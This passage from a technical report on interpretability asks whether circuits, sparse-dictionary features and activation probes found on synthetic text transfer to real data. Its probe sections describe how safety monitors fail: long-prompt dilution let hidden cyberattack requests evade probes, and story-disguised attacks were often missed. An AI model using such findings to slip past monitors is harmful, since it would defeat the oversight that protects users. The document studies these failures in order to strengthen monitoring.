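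This result is closer to ordinary use than an agreement test, but it establishes less about the circuit. Removing edges shows that the model needs them for the new questions, but not that the circuit alone would be enough to answer them. For example, if the circuit contained the component that copies words from the passage but nothing else the new questions require, removing the circuit would still ruin the answers.

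### Templates that lead to different circuits

Other studies found that a small change in wording can produce a very different circuit. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from 15 templates, each with a singular and a plural version, and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for every prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error was below 0.2. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0.

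The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Noise in the search can't fully explain this contrast, because it would also reduce the overlap within the groups. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia 160M and for two other tasks. They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in unlimited ways.

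However, the agreement templates differ in more than wording. In "The keys from the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "keys", so attention has to carry that noun's number to the end of the prompt. In "The keys that the guard", the next verb has to agree with "guard", which is already the last word. A model could use different edges for the two cases. This may explain part of the division into groups, although we still expect both kinds of prompt to share some of the final steps that select a verb form.

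Yao and colleagues' circuit fits this explanation. Of the four templates in the table, its necessity and sufficiency were lowest for the one with nothing between the subject and the verb, where the number doesn't have to be carried across other words. When they inserted the circuit's activations from such sentences into the other templates, sufficiency was only 53% to 59%, compared with 84% when both prompts came from the original template. But the circuit comes from a different model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

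Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights use the same circuit for more templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But for one of the two coding tasks, this overlap rose to about the same level as the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing their few remaining components across tasks, rather than merging several methods for one task into one.

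### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can have low overlap even when the model processes their prompts the same way. Suppose that either of two edges, e₁ and e₂, can carry a subject's number to the end of a prompt. If the search tests e₁ first, removing it changes nothing because e₂ still works, so the search discards e₁ and then has to keep e₂. On slightly different prompts, it might discard e₂ first and keep e₁. The two circuits would have no edges in common, although both routes are available to the model in both cases.

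In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits on the prompts used to find other circuits. The task was to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. They divided the vocabulary of the Pythia models into four bands, from rare to common tokens in the Pile, and added a control in which tokens appeared according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

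The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the models seemed to copy rare and common tokens by the same method. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that performed the same computation, so a difference in edges alone does not show that a model uses different methods.

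To check that their method could detect a difference between circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to give a memorized answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, they removed components to confirm that the two behaviors relied on different ones. Their method then correctly found that the circuits differed in structure and function. In the copying experiment, the method could still have missed very small differences in accuracy, as well as any specialization within a component or at particular token positions.

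This result matters for sampled text, which contains too few rare words. If a model copies rare tokens with the same mechanism as common ones, a circuit found on sampled text could still work for rare words in real text. But copying hardly depends on a token's meaning. A model may need different features to interpret a rare legal term than to interpret a common word, and the copying experiment doesn't test this.

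Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons for subject-verb agreement. The circuits again differed by token frequency but worked across frequency bands, and a shared core recovered nearly all of their accuracy. This weakens the inference that circuits with low overlap are separate mechanisms, but it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues, because varying word frequency is a milder change than varying sentence structure. Wu and colleagues also describe one circuit that failed to transfer. When they patched it from one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, the model favored a singular verb instead.

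The result of a transfer test depends partly on how much of the network the researcher leaves intact. Suppose the search selects three of a head's 100 outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps only those three, but a more common kind of test keeps all 100, including the 97 it rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit could therefore seem to work on new text mainly because the test restored much of the model. The tests by Xu and by Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because they alter the circuit and leave the rest of the network running normally, but this also means their main results don't show how well the circuit would work alone.

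### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit in language models performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit finds the names, excludes the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Researchers found it using prompts made by filling a few templates with different names, places and objects.

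Later work has found inputs on which this circuit does badly. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that circuit discovery generalizes poorly to adversarial examples. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the same research showed that the circuit can also fail systematically on benign inputs. An average score can hide such failures if the circuit works on most prompts.

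Some of the trouble may come from the search method rather than the model. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a standard gradient method couldn't find a faithful circuit for a single indirect object prompt. When the same method was run on paraphrases of the prompt, it found small circuits that were faithful on the original. So the model contained a small circuit for that prompt, and a different wording helped the method find it. This is only one example, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if each wording always had its own circuit.

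There is also evidence that the model's method varies across prompts. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that circuits for individual indirect object prompts cluster into families. If one family handles prompts that name the giver first and another handles the rest, a circuit averaged over both might not describe either very well.

### Why some circuits transfer better than others

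Yao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both studied subject-verb agreement, but one study found a circuit that transferred to most new sentences and the other found almost separate circuits for two groups of templates, so the simplicity of the task doesn't explain the results. Simplicity may help within a task, since random-token copying leaves fewer aspects of the prompt to vary, but a simple grammar rule can require several different computations.

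The number of routes through the network is a better explanation. In the final version of Pythia 1B, the main agreement head scored 67% on the lower of necessity and sufficiency, and the next best head scored 14%. A search that finds the main head therefore finds most of the pathway that carries grammatical number. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the known indirect object circuit includes backup heads, which can do the same job as the main ones. A search may find one route on some prompts and another on others, and removing either may have little effect.

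A model can also change which components it uses while its behavior stays the same. Early in Pythia 1B's training, two other heads carried most of the agreement signal. The final head took over later, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. Good performance on two kinds of text is therefore not evidence that the model uses the same components for both.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The successes come mostly from changing a known circuit and observing the effect on new text, while Wu and colleagues' main result comes from comparing lists of edges. If Wu and colleagues had tested every circuit on every template, some of the apparent differences might have disappeared, as those for token frequency did. But the choice of measurement can't explain the agreement circuit's failure after adverbs or the indirect object circuit's failures, because those tests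 measured the circuits' effects directly.

Text sampled from a model is more varied than a single template, so it might include the adverbs that Yao and colleagues' original prompts lacked. But if a researcher averages the edge scores over all the text, the search could still miss edges that matter only in sentences with those adverbs. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on the 2% of sentences with an adverb before the verb and no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.02, so the search would rank it below an edge with an effect of 0.05 on every sentence. A researcher could avoid this by finding a circuit for each type of sentence and then testing it on the other types.

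## Checking a finding with little or no real data

The researchers in the circuit studies could test transfer because they had natural text. Someone who studies a downloaded model may have only a few hundred real inputs, such as a sample of user requests, or none. A few hundred inputs are enough to check a fairly common mechanism but not a rare one.

### With a few hundred real examples

Suppose an analyst finds a latent on sampled text that seems to represent dates, and has 300 real passages that played no part in finding it. They can run three tests:

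- Run the model on the passages and check that the latent is active at dates and inactive elsewhere.
- Subtract the latent's contribution to the activations and check that the model gives less probability to the correct year, as it did on sampled text. Subtracting an unrelated latent of similar size shows how much damage any such change would do.
- Keep only the components that supposedly predict dates, and replace the other activations with ones from other real passages. The drop in performance shows how much of the behavior the explanation leaves out.

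Before running the tests, the analyst should decide what counts as a failure on a single passage. If the finding fails on a fraction p of real inputs, the chance that it passes on n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n examples, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 examples, the failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. One failure raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

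The rule does not exclude rarer failures. A finding that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing on all 300. The examples also have to be independent, and 300 sentences from ten web pages are not. If only 12 of the 300 passages contain a date, n is 12 for claims about dates, and passing on all 12 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Checking many findings at once requires a stricter threshold. For 1,000 findings, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/1,000 changes the rule from 3/n to about 10/n.

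By the same arithmetic, a latent that is inactive in all 300 passages is probably active in fewer than 1% of real passages, but it could still be a rare feature and not an artifact. To look for features missing from a dictionary fitted on sampled text, the analyst can use the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on the real passages and read the passages it reconstructs worst. A feature that occurs in 1% of passages has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the 300, but the analyst still has to notice it.

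Real inputs can also help show how unusual the synthesized ones are. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) fitted sparse dictionaries to several layers of two ImageNet classifiers. They scored each new image by how closely its latents matched the average latents for the class the network predicted. On average, the scores detected unfamiliar and corrupted images better than seven existing methods. The most informative layer varied with the kind of image, so checking only the last layer could miss a difference.

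An analyst could score optimized images in the same way. But Karmacharya and colleagues computed the averages from the whole training set, and a few hundred photographs wouldn't cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A developer who can't release the photographs could perhaps release the averages. As with the path-similarity check, a bad score would be a warning, but a good one wouldn't show that a particular mechanism holds on real data.

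### With no real data

Without any real inputs, an analyst can still repeat the analysis with different random seeds. A latent that appears in only one run may be an accident of fitting. But every run uses the same synthetic text, so a latent that reflects a quirk of that text can appear in all of them.

Synthesizing inputs in several ways is a better check, but agreement between the methods is still weak evidence. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of producing a particular artifact. If their errors were independent, all three would produce it only 0.8% of the time. But if the artifact comes from a property of the network that affects all three methods equally, they would all produce it 20% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues' silent units are an example, since any method that pushes activations far above the natural range could activate them.

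Different methods can also miss the same things. Sampling at several temperatures won't reveal a backdoor if the model almost never writes the trigger, and an optimizer may find substitutes for the trigger each time. Agreement between optimized and sampled inputs is more convincing than agreement between two kinds of optimized input, because optimization and sampling usually produce different errors. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because it shows which findings depend on the method.

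The best option is probably to calibrate the procedure on an open model with a known training corpus, such as Pythia or OLMo. The analyst repeats the whole procedure without looking at the corpus, writes down the findings, and then tests them on the corpus. The repeat has to include any judgment calls, such as discarding latents that look meaningless. Planting backdoors in the open model adds some cases where the correct finding is known in advance.

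If 40 of 50 findings hold on the corpus, the estimated success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. That interval accounts for chance in which findings the analyst tested, but not for differences between the open model and the one the analyst cares about, which may be larger and trained differently. Calibrating on several open models would at least show how much the success rate varies between models.

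### Probes trained on model-written text

Most of researchers' experience with transfer from synthetic to real data comes from linear probes, simple classifiers on a model's activations. A basic probe computes w·a + b, where a is an activation vector and training sets w and b. Developers want probes that flag dangerous conversations, but they often have few real examples, so they use a language model to write some. This text usually comes from a different model than the one they monitor, so it is synthetic but not a synthesized input in this report's sense.

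In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent pairs of situations and then write messages for each. They also removed examples whose label could be guessed from a single word.

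On the generated text, probes worked about equally well across languages, tones, lengths and styles. The researchers then tested them on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The best probe on their development data had an average AUROC of 0.916. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

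That is a good result, but the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations with its threshold set to flag 1% of the others. It also depended on certain words. It flagged a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". GPT-4o labeled both the training and test examples, so some of the probe's success may come from learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although human labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

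Further training on as few as 32 real examples from the test sources improved the probes, and the generated text remained useful even with 256 such examples. An analyst with 300 real examples could train on 32 and test on the other 268. If no failures appeared in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.1%, only slightly higher than the 1% from testing on all 300.

### When generated examples fall short

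How well generated text works depends on what the probe has to detect. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, studied training text that the monitored model didn't produce. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that they found the method of generating the text matters much more for some behaviors than for others, and most for behaviors defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. They also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

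Checkervarty compared three targets on Google's Gemma 3 27B: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four other language models wrote the training examples. One prompt gave them only the definition of the target and an example, while another also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. With 590 training examples, the average AUROC across the four writers was:

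| Target | General prompt | Prompt describing the test conversations | Training on the test distribution itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Following instructions | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that probes can detect all three properties almost perfectly, so the generated text must cause much of the gap. Adding more generated text didn't always help. With Llama's examples from the general prompt, AUROC for following instructions fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

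The gap remained even when Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation. Every probe trained on real examples reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, but those trained on generated examples leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Having a language model read real examples and write new prompts from them raised AUROC by up to 0.23. Checkervarty also used real examples to decide when to stop training each probe. An analyst without real examples would need another stopping rule and might do worse.

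For anyone who has only generated text, the most worrying result concerns transfer between kinds of conversation. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, first entirely within the generated examples and then entirely within the real ones. The median AUROC was:

| Target | Within generated examples | Within real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
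| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The targets rank in the same order on generated and real text, so the generated text did show which would be hardest. But it made transfer look much easier than it was. For following instructions, an apparently decent score of 0.80 on generated text corresponded to a score not far above chance on real text. The smaller size of the real datasets for that target may explain part of the difference, but the real datasets for high-stakes situations were larger than the generated ones and still gave lower scores. A language model may write different kinds of conversation in a similar style, making them more alike than real ones.

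Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar limit when they used a language model to write variations on one to ten real spam emails. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real emails. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical, so the larger sets contained less new information than their size suggests.

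### A shift in length

A probe can also fail on new data when the property it detects hasn't changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included attack prompts collected by security experts, ordinary user traffic, and synthetic conversations. Nearly all the probes learned only from short inputs. The researchers then hid attacks in very long prompts full of code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

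| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt. Suppose 1,000 tokens of an attack score 9 each and the other 899,000 tokens score −1. The plain average is about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. The window version averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which here is 9.

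The window version was trained only on short prompts, so what it learned about attacks must have carried over to long ones. The older probes probably failed mainly because of how they combined the scores. Someone who saw only the 99.1% figure might have concluded that Gemini represents attacks differently in long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, so a remedy needs testing on both.

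The window version still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe and diverse training data. Passing uncertain cases to a full language model reduced the errors further. Doing this for about 8% of prompts was enough to beat either the probe or that language model alone.

A probe that transfers well between synthetic and real text supports only the weakest claim about a mechanism. It shows that the same direction distinguishes the two classes in both kinds of text, but the model may not use that direction to produce its output.

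### A direct test of dictionaries and circuits

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for sparse dictionaries, since Cho and colleagues matched latents only between seeds. A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose an open model with a known corpus. Sample text from it at temperature 1 without truncation, and take an equal number of tokens from the corpus in documents of similar length. Set aside other corpus text for testing.
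2. Fit five dictionaries on each source, using a different seed and different documents for each. Dictionaries from the two sources necessarily use different documents, so those from the same source should too.
3. Match the latents between every pair of dictionaries. This gives ten pairs within the corpus, ten within the samples, and 25 mixed pairs.
4. On the held-out corpus text, measure how often each latent is active and how much removing it changes the model's predictions where it is active.

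The number of seeds matters because pairs that share a dictionary aren't independent. To test whether the source makes a difference, researchers can shuffle the labels "corpus" and "sample" among the dictionaries and see how often a random division gives a gap at least as large as the real one. Ten dictionaries can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Two dictionaries per source can be split in only three ways, so even complete separation would give a p-value of 1/3. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four dictionaries per source.

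Fitting another set of dictionaries on text from a different model trained on the same corpus would help explain any gap. If these dictionaries differed from the corpus dictionaries in the same way, the cause would probably be model-written text in general, not the studied model's text in particular.

For circuits, researchers could choose a behavior such as subject-verb agreement and collect example sentences from both model-generated text and a real corpus. They would pair each sentence with a version that has the opposite grammatical number, use each source to find several circuits, and test all the circuits on held-out corpus sentences. They should report results separately for different sentence structures, including sentences with an adverb before the verb. Comparing the circuits' edges wouldn't be enough, because different edges can perform the same function.

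The possible results would have different implications:

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Mixed pairs share about as many latents as corpus pairs, and the shared latents have similar effects on corpus text | The features transfer |
| Some latents recur in the sample dictionaries but are inactive or have no effect on corpus text | Sampling produces artifacts |
| Some latents recur in the corpus dictionaries and affect predictions, but no sample dictionary contains them | Sampling causes omissions |
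| Mixed pairs share fewer latents but span nearly the same space | Individual latents don't transfer, but the samples may not have omitted anything |
| Circuits from samples work as well on corpus sentences as circuits from the corpus | The circuits transfer |
| Circuits from samples do worse on some sentence structures | The circuits transfer only to the other structures |

The researchers would have to decide in advance what "about as many" means. They might count the result as transfer if the whole confidence interval for the gap fell within three percentage points of zero. A gap that isn't statistically significant wouldn't be enough, because the experiment could have been too small to detect a difference. A gap clearly larger than three points would count against transfer of individual latents.

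Researchers should also group the latents by how often they are active on corpus text, because an overall average could hide differences between common and rare features. LeBrun and colleagues' work on rare sequences suggests that common features may transfer while rare ones don't. Even if the test succeeds on a base model, chat models would remain untested, and they may process their own text differently from other text.
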